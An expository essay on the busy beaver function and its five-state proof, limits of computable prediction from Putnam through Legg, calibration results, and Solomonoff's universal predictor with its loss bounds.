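The mathematician Tibor Radó wanted a very simple example of a function that no program can compute, and in 1962 he found one in what he called the busy beaver game. Take all the Turing machines with n states and the two symbols 0 and 1, and start each on a tape of 0s. Some run for ever. Among the others, S(n) is the largest number of steps that any machine takes before it halts, and Σ(n) is the largest number of 1s that any of them leaves on the tape. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) list the known values of S in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, their account of the five-state proof:

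| States | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S(n) | 1 | 6 | 21 | 107 | 47,176,870 |

Anyone who knows S(n) can predict whether an n-state machine will halt by running it for S(n) steps, because a machine still running after that will never stop. A program that computed S(n) for every n would therefore solve the halting problem for blank tapes, and so for all inputs, because one can add states that write the input first. A program that computed an upper bound for S(n) would also solve it. No program can solve the halting problem, so no computable function is an upper bound for S.

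S eventually exceeds every computable function and stays above it. Let f be any computable function whose values are whole numbers, 0 or more. Define g(n) = f(0) + f(1) + ... + f(n) + 1, which is also computable, never decreases and is always greater than f(n). For each n, we can build a machine that writes n 1s on the blank tape, doubles them to 2n, computes g(2n), leaves that many 1s on the tape and halts. Writing the first n 1s takes n states, and everything else takes c states, whatever n is. The machine writes at most one 1 per step, so it runs for at least g(2n) steps, and S(n + c) ≥ g(2n). Once n is at least c, 2n is at least n + c, so g(2n) ≥ g(n + c) > f(n + c). S is therefore greater than f for every number of states from 2c upwards.

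So there is no computable rule for how long to watch a program of a given size before concluding that it will never stop.

### Listing the machines

In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. To show that no other five-state machine runs longer before halting, someone had to prove that each machine still running at that point never halts, as Scott Aaronson explains in *Busy Beaver Updates*. Allen Brady, who had settled the four-state case, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the five-state value. Tristan Stérin set up the Busy Beaver Challenge in 2022 to attempt it, and an anonymous contributor called mxdys completed the proof in 2024.

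A five-state machine has ten entries in its table of instructions, one for each combination of a state and a symbol. Each entry either halts the machine or gives one of 20 instructions (two symbols to write, two directions and five next states). This makes 21¹⁰ possible tables, or about 16.7 trillion.

Most of these are redundant. The proof starts from an empty table and runs the machine until it reaches a missing entry, then branches into one new machine for each way of filling it in. Entries that a machine never uses stay empty. For example, if the first instruction is to write 0, move right and stay in the same state, the machine moves right forever whatever the other nine entries are, so one argument covers 794 billion tables. The proof also skips mirror images and machines that differ only in the names of their states, which leaves 181,385,789 machines. Nobody could have known this number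 in advance, because the proof branches only when a machine halts by reaching a missing entry.

### What settled most of them

The group wrote several programs that it called deciders. They are weaker than the deciders of the previous section because they may answer "unknown", but they always finish and their other answers are always right. Each machine went through a series of them until one gave an answer. Blanchard and colleagues report how many machines each method settled:

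| Method | Machines settled |
|---|---|
| Short simulation and loop detection | 175,373,810 |
| Closed sets based on short strings of symbols | 6,005,142 |
| Closed sets based on repeated blocks | 6,577 |
| Closed sets described by finite automata | 23 |
| Closed sets described by automata with running totals | 17 |
| Simulation for up to 47,176,870 steps | 183 |
| Reduction to a machine already settled | 24 |
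| Individual proofs | 13 |
| **Total** | **181,385,789** |

Running each machine for 130 steps was enough to settle the behaviour of 96.7 per cent of them. By then about 48.4 million had halted and 127 million had entered a recognisable loop. A few of the looping machines return to exactly the same tape, state and head position. Far more of them repeat a pattern while moving steadily along the tape, so they never halt or return to an earlier configuration.

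Other machines need a more general argument. A machine never halts if its starting configuration belongs to a set that contains no halting configuration and is closed, meaning that one step from any member leads to another member. The set may include many configurations that the machine never reaches, which makes it much easier to describe than the machine's actual history. For instance, if a machine halts only when it reads a 0 in its fifth state, it is enough to find a closed set that includes the starting configuration and in which the machine always reads a 1 in that state. Neural network verifiers use bounds in much the same way.

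The deciders differ mainly in how they describe the set. The one that settled 6 million machines records the short strings of symbols that can occur on either side of the head. Another treats a block that has repeated several times as if it could repeat any number of times. A finite automaton, which reads symbols one by one with a fixed number of states and no other memory, can describe more complicated sets, but it cannot check whether a row of 0s is followed by equally many 1s unless it is given a running total. For the 40 machines that needed automata, with or without a running total, contributors found the automata beforehand, and the proof only checks that they work.

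### The last thirteen

Thirteen machines needed individual proofs. Georgi Georgiev, a Bulgarian programmer who goes by the name Skelet, had singled out all of them in 2003, though he marked five as easy to prove by hand.

Each of those five machines keeps three numbers on the tape in a fixed relation and would halt if that relation ever broke. Another five run two binary counters, one at each end of the tape. When one counter overflows, the machine goes through a complicated reset, and it would halt if a second overflow happened before the reset ended. The proofs show that this never happens.

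Each of the remaining three is unlike any other. Skelet #1 enters a loop, but only after about 5.42 × 10⁵¹ steps, and the loop is 8,468,569,863 steps long. At 10¹⁸ steps a second, ordinary simulation would take more than 10²⁶ years to reach it. Contributors found the loop with a simulator that jumps over many steps at once. Skelet #10 runs two counters that represent numbers as sums of Fibonacci numbers (17 is 13 + 3 + 1, for example), and it would halt if the counters got out of sync. Skelet #17, the last to be settled, transforms a list of numbers and would halt if the first two became zero while all the others were even. Its formal proof is almost 7,000 lines long.

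These machines turned up because the list includes every five-state machine, not because anyone specially designed them. How simple a small program looks is a poor guide to how it behaves.

### What the computer checked

The weak point of the four-state proof was that Brady examined the last machines by reading long printouts, and wrote that he had satisfied himself that none would stop. For five states, mxdys assembled a complete proof in Coq (since renamed Rocq), a program that checks every step of a formal proof. mxdys reused Coq proofs that two other contributors, Maja Kądziołka and Jason Yuen, had already written for twelve of the last thirteen machines. Coq checks that the list omits no relevant machine and that the deciders are correct, and then runs the deciders. This takes about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. The proof uses one extra, uncontroversial axiom, that two functions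 are equal if they give the same output for every input. A reader who trusts Coq needs to check only the 121 lines that state the theorem and its definitions.

The same code confirms the values for two, three and four states. It does not formally prove that Σ(5) = 4,098. Blanchard and colleagues calculated that from the verified list of machines, and three independent calculations agreed. The result also depends less on trusting Coq itself now that the proof has been translated into Lean, another proof assistant. Marcelo Fornet used Anthropic's AI model Claude to translate most of it in July 2026, and translations for Skelet #1 and Skelet #17 completed it on 25 July, according to the project's monthly report, BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026).

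All this applies only to blank tapes. A five-state machine can start on infinitely many other tapes, and nobody knows whether any of these machines is universal. If one is, no program can decide for every starting tape whether that machine will halt.

### Six states and Antihydra

With five states, a very simple predictor works by running the machine for 47,176,870 steps, which is easy on a modern computer. With six, nobody could do this even if they knew S(6), because it is too many steps to run. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, the current record, from June 2025, shows that S(6) is larger than a number defined by three towers of 10s, in which each 10 is the exponent of the one below. The first tower has eight 10s, its value is the height of the second, and the second's value is the height of the third. S(6) is larger than the value of the third tower.

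In June 2024, mxdys noticed another machine, called Antihydra. After 11 steps, its tape holds two blocks of 1s, the first empty and the second of length 4. The machine then makes repeated passes through the second block, each of which makes it about one and a half times as long. If the second block's length was even before the pass, the first block grows by two, and if it was odd, the first block shrinks by one. Antihydra halts if it has to shrink the first block when that block is empty.

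Adding 4 to the length of the second block makes the arithmetic simpler. Start with 8, and keep multiplying by 3/2, rounding down when necessary. Keep a counter that starts at 0, and add 2 for each even number and subtract 1 for each odd one:

| Number | 8 | 12 | 18 | 27 | 40 | 60 | 90 | 135 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter afterwards | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 10 |

The machine halts if and only if the counter ever reaches −1, which would mean that more than two-thirds of the numbers so far had been odd. Whether this happens is a question similar to the notoriously difficult Collatz problem, the question of whether every starting number eventually leads to 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd.

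Almost everyone who has studied Antihydra expects it to run for ever. If the numbers were odd or even at random, like coin tosses, the counter would rise by half a point per round on average. Let r be the chance that the counter ever falls below its current value. Half the time it falls at once. Otherwise it rises by two and then has to fall by three, so r = 1/2 + r³/2, which gives r = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra*, contributors have simulated 2³⁸ rounds, after which the counter was above 2³⁷. If the numbers behaved randomly, the chance of falling from there to −1 would have more than 28 billion zeros after the decimal point before the first nonzero digit.

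But the sequence is not random, and nobody has proved that it behaves enough like a random one. Blanchard and colleagues warn that bad models of this kind can give a halting probability of 1 to machines that provably never halt. The estimate is a good reason to expect Antihydra to run for ever, but determining the value of S(6) requires a proof.

AI has recently helped with the six-state problem as a whole. About 1,214 of some 33 billion machines were unsettled in September 2025. By the end of August 2026, 999 remained, counting equivalent machines once. That month mxdys used a language model to produce proofs for 20 machines, two of which had been confirmed when BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) for August described them. The count fell to 797 by the end of September, and BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) for that month attributes much of the speed-up to AI solvers. Many of the machines settled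 in September were counters, whose behaviour is complicated but orderly. Antihydra was still on the wiki's list of unsolved problems in late October, and S(6) was unknown in November.

Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6). They admit that others have made similar predictions. Radó called the four-state case "entirely hopeless at present" in 1963, and Brady was wrong about five states. Such predictions have a poor record, and AI is quickly settling the remaining machines. However, at least a dozen six-state machines resemble Antihydra, and no five-state machine does.

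### Where proof runs out

Undecidability rules out a single method that settles the behaviour of machines of every size, but it doesn't rule out a complete answer for a given size. The five-state proof gives such an answer using deciders that work on particular kinds of behaviour, along with new arguments that people had to invent for the remaining machines.

Some machines with more states encode famous problems. One 25-state machine halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, so determining S(25) requires settling the conjecture. Other machines search for contradictions in the axioms of mathematics. In 2023 the smallest known machine that halts if and only if ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is inconsistent had 748 states. A machine with 230 states is enough, according to an October 2026 Mastodon post by theHigherGeometer (2026), which links to a formal proof in Rocq.

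Suppose ZFC could prove that S(230) is some number k. Running the 230-state machine for k steps is a finite calculation, so ZFC could also prove whether the machine halts within k steps. If it does not, ZFC could prove that it never halts, and therefore that ZFC is consistent. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. So if ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove the value of S(230). A mathematician who accepts stronger axioms may be able to prove that this machine runs for ever, but some larger machine searches for contradictions in the stronger axioms, and if those axioms are consistent, they cannot prove that the larger machine runs for ever.

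The 230-state construction is only the best so far, and Aaronson conjectures that the standard axioms already fail to determine S(20). In November 2026 a contributor used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to find a 192-state machine that halts if and only if New Foundations, an alternative set theory, is inconsistent, according to a project report quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026).

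## A sequence built to defeat any given predictor

The last two sections dealt with people who have a program's code. Someone who sees only the outputs has to learn the pattern from them. The philosopher Hilary Putnam proved in 1963 that for every computable predictor, there is a computable sequence (one that a program can produce) that it never learns.

### Putnam's argument

Putnam was attacking Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, which aimed to give a formula for how strongly any evidence supports any hypothesis. He reasoned that a machine following the correct formula would be a "cleverest possible" learning machine. He required this machine to eventually detect every computable pattern and to make computable predictions.

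Sterkenburg gives a short proof that nothing can meet both conditions. For any computable predictor, a program can build a sequence one symbol at a time by calculating the predictor's probabilities for the next symbol, given the symbols so far, and adding a symbol with a probability of at most 1/2. The sequence is computable because a program that contains the predictor generates it. The predictor never gives the next symbol a probability above 1/2, so it loses at least 1 bit per symbol, while a predictor that contains the program for the sequence loses nothing. If the two probabilities are so close that a program cannot tell which is smaller, either symbol will do.

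For example, suppose a predictor names whichever bit has been more frequent so far, and 0 when there is a tie. Contradicting it every time produces 101010...:

| Seen so far | nothing | 1 | 10 | 101 | 1010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Next bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

This pattern is easy to predict. A predictor that always predicts the *less* frequent bit so far, and 1 when there is a tie, gets every bit right. That predictor is wrong at every step on 000000..., which the first one predicts perfectly. So a sequence that defeats one predictor can be easy for another. The predictor's code determines its whole defeating sequence in advance, so no opponent needs to watch and adapt (a later section covers opponents who do). Adding the sequence to the predictor as a special case creates a new predictor, which has its own defeating sequence.

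Carnap did not think a learning machine had to detect every computable pattern. When Putnam gave the example of a law that the objects at prime-numbered positions are red, Carnap replied that no physicist would take such a law seriously. He wanted to consider only laws in which each symbol depends on a fixed number of the symbols just before it. This restriction avoids the theorem, but it also excludes Turing's sequence 001011011101111..., because working out when each block of 1s should end requires looking further and further back. Putnam held that scientists could establish a law like the one about primes, so an adequate formula should be able to as well.

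Putnam's alternative was to let scientists propose hypotheses over time and always use the earliest one that fits all the data. If anyone ever proposes the true hypothesis, this method will eventually settle on it. In *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (2018), Sterkenburg argues that this is no real advantage over Carnap's approach. The method doesn't specify where the hypotheses come from. Once a program supplies them, the method becomes a computable predictor, and the diagonal argument defeats it too. Ray Solomonoff's 1964 proposal instead weakens the second condition by using probabilities that a program can only approximate from below.

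### What a predictor can learn

E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that Putnam's method does work if a program can list all the hypotheses in advance. In Gold's problem, the learner must find a program for the sequence. Jānis Bārzdiņš studied the closely related problem of *next-value prediction*, in which the learner must always name a next symbol and may make only finitely many mistakes.

Suppose one program can calculate any symbol of any sequence on a list. A predictor can then find the first sequence on the list that matches the data so far and predict that sequence's next symbol. Each mistake eliminates at least one sequence, so if the true sequence is nth on the list, the predictor makes at most n − 1 mistakes.

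Freivalds, Bārzdiņš and Podnieks, in *Inductive Inference of Recursive Functions* (1991), prove that a weighted vote does much better than following the first fit. For binary sequences, the predictor gives the nth sequence a weight of 1/(n(n + 1)), so that the weights add up to 1. At each step, it predicts the symbol with more weight behind it among the sequences that still fit. Each wrong prediction removes at least half of the remaining weight, so after k mistakes at most 1/2ᵏ is left. The true sequence is never removed, so what is left must be at least its weight, 1/(n(n + 1)), and k is therefore at most log₂(n(n + 1)). For the millionth sequence, this allows at most 39 mistakes, whereas following the first fit can lead to 999,999.

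The difference shows up on a simple list of sequences, where the nth is n − 1 ones followed by zeros for ever. A predictor that follows the first fit predicts a zero at every step, so it makes n − 1 mistakes on the nth sequence. The weighted vote makes at most two mistakes, one at the start and one when the zeros begin.

Weights that shrink more slowly reduce the bound to log₂ n plus much smaller terms. This result goes back to Barzdiņš and Freivald's *On the prediction of general recursive functions* (1972). A program can only approximate the infinite sums, but this barely changes the bound. No predictor can do much better on every list. Suppose the list contains every finite string followed by zeros for ever, with the shortest strings first. For any predictor and any k, some string of k symbols makes all k predictions wrong, and it is among the first 2ᵏ⁺¹ entries. The predictor therefore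 makes at least k mistakes on a sequence for which log₂ n is less than k + 1.

Making so few mistakes can take an enormous amount of computation. Podnieks (1977), in *Computational complexity of prediction strategies*, proved that strategies that make about log₂ n mistakes can need 2 to the power 2ᶜᵐ steps to make the mth prediction, where c is a constant.

If a predictor always answers, the sequences it can learn all belong to a list that one program can calculate. Belot's *Mechanical Turkeys* gives a proof of this theorem, which Bārzdiņš published in 1972. The proof builds the list by taking each finite string and extending it for ever with whatever the predictor says comes next. If the predictor learns a sequence, it makes no mistakes after some point, so extending the string up to that point produces the whole sequence. No such list contains every computable sequence, for the same reason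 that no program can list exactly the total computable functions.

### Predictors that sometimes never answer

Putnam's construction works only if the predictor gives an answer at every step. If a predictor may run for ever on some inputs, the program built to contradict it may wait for ever for an answer. Belot shows that such predictors can learn more than those that always answer.

One of his examples uses sequences that begin with a description of themselves. Each starts with k zeros and then a 1, and the whole sequence is the output of the kth program. A predictor can predict 0 until the first 1 appears, then count the zeros and run the kth program to predict the rest, making only one mistake. On other sequences, however, the kth program may never answer. No predictor that always answers can learn all the self-describing sequences.

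A 1975 result by Karlis Podnieks does not depend on any such code. After n symbols, his predictor searches roughly the first log₂ n programs for one that reproduces all the data and outputs at least one more symbol, which it uses as its prediction. A program that has led to a wrong prediction no longer fits the data, so it is never used again. The predictor therefore gives at most about 20 wrong answers in the first million symbols. On any computable sequence, it fails to answer only finitely often, so its proportion of failures, counting both wrong and missing answers, falls to zero.

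The predictor may still make infinitely many mistakes. Podnieks had proved in 1974 that every predictor, even one that sometimes fails to answer, makes infinitely many mistakes on some computable sequence. Anyone using this predictor would also have no general way to tell a slow answer from one that will never come.

We can also avoid the diagonal argument by making assumptions about the source. In *Computable Prediction of Infinite Binary Sequences with Zero-One Loss*, Steifer (2019) considers computable sources that are stationary and ergodic, meaning roughly that their statistics do not change over time and can be learned from one long run. A single predictor, which always gives an answer, achieves the lowest possible long-run error rate on typical sequences from every such source. The sequence that contradicts this predictor at every step is not typical of any of these sources.

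### How complex a powerful predictor must be

Since no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence, a more modest goal is a predictor that learns all the fairly simple ones. Shane Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) investigates how complex such a predictor would have to be. It extends Kolmogorov complexity to infinite sequences, defining a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest program that prints it for ever. The predictors always answer 0 or 1, and they *learn* a sequence if they make only finitely many mistakes on it.

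Every computable sequence has a predictor that contains a program for it, and this predictor need only be a fixed number of bits longer than the shortest such program. A predictor can also be far simpler than a sequence it learns. For example, a predictor that always predicts 0 learns every sequence that eventually becomes all zeros, however complex its beginning.

But no simple predictor can learn all sequences up to a high complexity. Suppose a predictor p learns every sequence of complexity n or less. We can write a program that contains p and prints the opposite of each prediction p makes. This program is only a fixed number of bits, c, longer than p. p is wrong about every symbol of the printed sequence, so the sequence has complexity greater than n. The program that prints it is therefore longer than n bits, so p is longer than n − c bits.

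A predictor of nearly this length is enough. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and some number h of them print symbols for ever. Legg builds h into the predictor. After seeing k symbols, the predictor runs all these programs in parallel until h of them have printed at least k + 1 symbols, which is bound to happen. It then finds one whose first k symbols match the data and copies its next symbol. Programs that will later stop printing may cause wrong predictions at first, but once k is large enough, only the h programs that print for ever get that far. Eventually, the only ones that still match the data are those that print the true sequence. Since h is less than 2ⁿ⁺¹, it takes about n + 1 bits to write, plus roughly 2 log₂(n + 1) bits to mark where it ends. For n = 1,000, this makes about 1,021 bits, plus a constant for the rest of the program.

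No program can calculate h from n. If one could, the predictor would need to contain only n, which takes about log₂ n bits, and would be too short to satisfy the lower bound. The proof shows that a suitable predictor exists for every n but gives no general method of writing it.

### Only very slow sequences need complex predictors

Legg also describes one short predictor that learns every sequence for which some program prints the nth symbol in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, for all n from some point on. After seeing n symbols, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps, finds the first one that prints those n symbols followed by another, and predicts that next symbol. The same method works with any computable limit in place of 2ⁿ, even 2 to the power 2ⁿ.

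After 100 symbols, the predictor allows each program about 2.5 × 10³⁰ steps, far more than any real computer has carried out. In principle, it can therefore predict sequences from real software, as long as the software receives no further input. It is useless in practice, because it doesn't try a program of a million bits until it has seen a million symbols, and by then it has to run about 2 to the power 1,000,000 programs. Like every other predictor, it has a sequence that defeats it, but the program that prints this sequence is even slower than the predictor, because it has to run the predictor at every step.

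For each n, Legg constructs a single computable sequence that no predictor shorter than n bits can learn. At each step, he finds the short predictor that has made the fewest mistakes so far and chooses a symbol that contradicts its prediction. If one of the short predictors ever stopped making mistakes, it would eventually have the best record, and the next symbol would then make it wrong again. The program for this sequence is about n bits long, and most of those bits record how many of the short programs always produce an answer.

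Legg, Poland and Zeugmann (*On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models*, 2008) see no hope for a practical algorithm that can learn any computable data. This is correct, but "any computable data" includes sequences that no physical computer could produce. Legg notes that limiting only the generating program's running time makes the problem trivial, because his short predictor then solves it. He suggests also limiting the predictor's resources and asking how quickly it learns. That question is harder and much closer to the one that matters for machine learning.

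### What nobody can prove about a powerful predictor

Legg's last theorem applies to any consistent formal system that can express the statement "p learns every sequence of complexity n or less". Above some value of n, no statement of this kind is provable in the system, for any p. He estimates that this value is around 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system and programming language.

We can show this with a program that searches through all proofs in the system until it finds one of a statement like this for a given n, and then prints the predictor p. The program needs to contain only the axioms, code for checking proofs, and n, so its length grows no faster than about log₂ n. If it found such a proof, it would be a short description of p. But any p that learns all those sequences has a complexity of at least about n, so a large n gives a contradiction.

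Legg concludes that the development of very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental, and that nobody can use mathematics to discover extremely powerful reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn from rewards. The theorem supports this less than it may seem to. It concerns one very demanding property, learning every sequence up to a given complexity regardless of how long the sequence takes to compute. One can still prove that a predictor learns a large and useful class of sequences, as Legg does for those computable within 2ⁿ steps. One can even prove that the 1,021-bit predictor works if the number h inside it is correct, but for large n one cannot prove that any particular number is the correct h. Experiments would not settle this either, since a predictor that has been right about every sequence so far may still fail on the next.

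### Probabilities and calibration

A forecaster who gives probabilities could aim for something easier than naming the next symbol. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid calls a forecaster well calibrated if, for example, it rains in the long run on 30 per cent of the days given a 30 per cent chance of rain. He proved that a coherent Bayesian, who starts with a probability distribution over all possible sequences and updates it as data arrive, assigns probability 1 to being well calibrated.

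Dawid doubted that any such forecaster would be calibrated on *every* sequence, and Oakes (1985) proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that none would be. Oakes makes the chance of rain depend on the forecast. If the forecast is x, the chance of rain is x + 1/2 when x is at most 1/2, and 1 − x when x is higher, so the forecast never equals the actual chance. For example, it rains on 80 per cent of the days with a 30 per cent forecast, and on 30 per cent of the days with a 70 per cent forecast.

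Dawid replied with a version that involves no chance. Belot retells it with snow in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (2013). It snows exactly when the forecast probability of snow is below 1/2. If the forecaster uses Laplace's rule of succession, this produces the sequence 010101..., where 1 means snow, and the forecasts are 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on. They approach 1/2, which matches the overall frequency of snow, but it snows on every day when the forecast is below 1/2 and never on the others.

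How common such failures are depends on what "common" means. Belot proves that, for any forecaster, the sequences that spoil its calibration are typical in a topological sense, which means that if two players take turns extending a string, one can always ruin the forecaster's calibration, whatever the other does. Yet every Bayesian forecaster gives the sequences that spoil its own calibration a total probability of zero. Belot thinks this casts doubt on whether such confidence is rational. However, the topological sense is a poor guide to what will happen. By that standard, even the sequences with 1s half the time in the long run are negligible, although a fair coin produces one with probability 1.

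### Forecasts chosen at random

Putnam's argument still applies if the predictor chooses at random. Suppose it outputs 0 or 1 with probabilities that depend on the past. As Legg explains, a program can estimate these probabilities and always print the symbol that the predictor is less likely to output. The predictor will then be right about half the time at best, which is better than being wrong every time but no better than tossing a coin.

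Calibration is different because a forecaster can benefit from drawing the probability it announces at random. This helps if the outcome is fixed before the draw, but Belot points out that it makes no difference if the weather can depend on the announced number, as in Dawid's example. Foster and Vohra's *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) shows that any forecaster that does not randomise will be miscalibrated on some sequence, whereas one that randomises can, with high probability, be approximately calibrated on any sequence.

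The arguments of Oakes and Dawid both depend on the chance of rain changing suddenly when the forecast crosses 1/2. If the chance of rain varied continuously with the forecast, there would always be a forecast that matched the chance of rain it led to, and the forecaster could announce that one. Randomising has a similar effect because it smooths the jump. Suppose the forecaster announces 49 or 51 per cent with equal probability. If the outcome cannot depend on which number is drawn, it will rain about equally often after each announcement. The forecaster can then raise both numbers if it rains more often than forecast, or lower them if it rains less often.

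Calibration is a much weaker requirement than accurate prediction. On the sequence 010101..., a forecaster who says 50 per cent every day is perfectly calibrated, even though a simple rule would be right every time. Dawid (1985), in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, uses a stricter test, which requires forecasts to be calibrated on every series of days that a program can select from earlier information, such as the even-numbered days. The constant forecast fails this test. If two computable forecasters pass it on the same data, the difference between their probabilities must approach zero.

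Randomising does not remove the log loss either. A program can calculate the average probability that a randomising forecaster gives to each symbol and always print the symbol with the lower average. The forecaster loses at least 1 bit per symbol on average on this sequence, because its average loss is never less than the loss from the average probability.

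## Solomonoff's predictor, which weighs every computable hypothesis

The weighted vote in the last section works for any list of sequences that one program can calculate. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed taking the vote among all programs, including those that sometimes run for ever. His predictor learns every computable sequence and every random source whose probabilities a program can calculate. Putnam's diagonal argument still applies, so no program can compute the predictor's output. Defenders value the predictor as an ideal that practical methods can approximate, while critics doubt that approximating it means much.

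### Programs written by coin tosses

Solomonoff's definition uses a universal machine that reads its program and prints its output one binary digit at a time, and cannot erase what it has printed. Suppose a fair coin toss determines each digit of the program. Solomonoff's prior, M, gives a string x the probability that the machine's output will begin with x. Any particular ℓ digits come up with probability 2^−ℓ, so M(x) is the sum of 2^−ℓ over all the programs that print x, where ℓ is the number of digits the machine has read by the time it finishes printing x. Each extra digit halves a program's contribution. The probability that the next symbol after x is 1 is M(x1) divided by M(x).

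The other common definition, found in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), mixes probabilistic hypotheses. Each hypothesis ν has a weight of 2^−K(ν), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that specifies it, and the mixture is ξ(x) = Σ 2^−K(ν) ν(x). No program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the sum of the weights at or below 1. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) explains that the two definitions agree up to a constant factor. A machine that follows fixed rules can also behave like a random source, because its program can copy coin tosses from its input to its output.

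A mixture of just three hypotheses shows how the weights change. Suppose "repeat 01" takes 5 bits, "all zeros" takes 3, and "fair coin", an instruction to copy the remaining tosses, takes 4. Their weights are 1/32, 1/8 and 1/16, which add up to 7/32. Dividing by this total gives them starting probabilities of 1/7, 4/7 and 2/7. The data are 0101010101:

| Seen so far | "Repeat 01" | "All zeros" | "Fair coin" | Probability given to the correct next symbol |
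|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1/7 | 4/7 | 2/7 | 6/7 |
| 0 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| 01 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 5/6 |
| 010 | 4/5 | 0 | 1/5 | 9/10 |
| 0101010101 | 512/513 | 0 | 1/513 | 1025/1026 |

The first 1 eliminates "all zeros". Each symbol doubles the odds of "repeat 01" against "fair coin", because "repeat 01" gave that symbol a probability of 1 and "fair coin" gave it 1/2. The last row also follows directly from multiplying each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to all ten symbols, which is 1/32 × 1 for "repeat 01" and 1/16 × 1/1,024 = 1/16,384 for "fair coin". The odds are 512 to 1, so the probability of "repeat 01" is 512/513.

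### How much the predictor can lose

Over the ten symbols, this small mixture loses 2.80 bits. "Fair coin" alone would have lost 10 bits, and "repeat 01" alone would have lost none. However long the pattern continued, the mixture would lose at most log₂ 7, or about 2.81 bits, in total, because "repeat 01" started with a probability of 1/7.

The same is true of any mixture. Suppose a hypothesis μ has weight w. The mixture's probability for x is a sum of terms that are never negative, and one of them is w × μ(x), so

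ξ(x) ≥ w × μ(x), and therefore −log ξ(x) ≤ −log μ(x) − log w.

The left side of the second inequality is the mixture's total loss, and −log μ(x) is the loss of μ, so the regret is at most −log w. Sterkenburg stresses that this holds for every sequence, whatever produced it. With a weight of 2^−K, the regret is at most K bits. If a computable predictor takes 1,000 bits to specify, the total loss of Solomonoff's predictor is at most 1,000 bits greater than that predictor's. Over a million symbols, the difference averages at most a thousandth of a bit per symbol.

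Solomonoff published his own bound 14 years after his original proposal, according to *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*. It limits the error in the predicted probabilities, assuming that the data come from a source μ whose probabilities a program can calculate. The average regret relative to the true source is the KL divergence, so the total divergence is at most K(μ) bits, or K(μ) ln 2 in natural logarithms. At each step, the divergence is at least the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities of the two symbols. The expected total of these squared errors over an infinite sequence is therefore at most K(μ) ln 2. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives half this figure because it counts the error on only one of the two symbols.

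For a source with a complexity of 1,000 bits, the total expected squared error is at most 693. A step where the predicted probability of a 1 is wrong by 0.1 adds 0.02 to the total, because the probability of a 0 is wrong by the same amount. Errors at least this large can therefore occur at no more than about 35,000 steps, averaged over the sequences that the source might produce. The bound doesn't determine when they occur.

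A simpler bound holds for sequences that follow a fixed rule. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) bounds the number of wrong predictions at about 1.4 times the length in bits of any program that prints the sequence. Counting the loss directly gives a slightly tighter bound. Each wrong prediction adds at least 1 bit to the total loss, which is at most the length of the program, so a 1,000-bit program allows at most 1,000 mistakes.

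Most of these mistakes may come early. Rathmanner and Hutter consider a source that repeats one complicated image forever. If the image has a complexity of a million bits, the overall bound allows about a million mistakes. But once the predictor has seen the image, a short copying program is enough to generate the rest of the sequence. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* gives a bound on the remaining mistakes, which replaces K(μ) with the complexity of the source given the data so far, plus a small term for the number of symbols seen.

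The predictor can also make odd predictions at particular points in a sequence. After n ones in a row, it gives a 0 a probability of roughly 2^−K(n), where K(n) is the complexity of n. As Rathmanner and Hutter point out, this makes a 0 more probable after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093. A program that prints a million ones and then a zero is short, while one that prints 982,093 ones first is longer because that number takes longer to specify. Both probabilities are tiny, and the sum of the probabilities of a 0 over all n is finite.

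Solomonoff's predictor learns the bias of a coin even when that bias is an uncomputable number, which violates the assumption that the source is computable. This is because Laplace's rule of succession is a short program that learns any bias, and the predictor's total loss exceeds that of Laplace's rule by at most a fixed number of bits. However, its total regret relative to the true probabilities is no longer bounded.

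### What semicomputable means

Calculating M(x) exactly would require knowing which programs will eventually print x, and the halting problem means that no program can determine this in general. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives a short proof that M cannot be computed. If a program could calculate M, Putnam's construction would produce a computable sequence whose first t symbols had a probability of at most 2^−t under M. But every computable sequence has some fixed positive weight w in the mixture, so M must give its first t symbols a probability of at least w. These two bounds contradict each other once 2^−t is smaller than w.

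A program can still approximate M(x) from below. It runs all programs in parallel, giving each more and more time, and adds 2^−ℓ to a total whenever a program of length ℓ finishes printing x. The total never falls, and it converges to M(x). Quantities that a program can approximate in this way are called *semicomputable*. Nobody can tell in general how close the total is, because a three-digit program that is still running might later print x and add 1/8.

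Some programs print a few symbols and then run for ever without printing any more. They may contribute to M(x) but not to M(x0) or M(x1), so M(x0) and M(x1) can add up to less than M(x). A function that loses probability in this way is called a *semimeasure*. One remedy is to rescale the probabilities of 0 and 1 coming next so that they add up to 1. Another is to leave out every program that ever stops printing.

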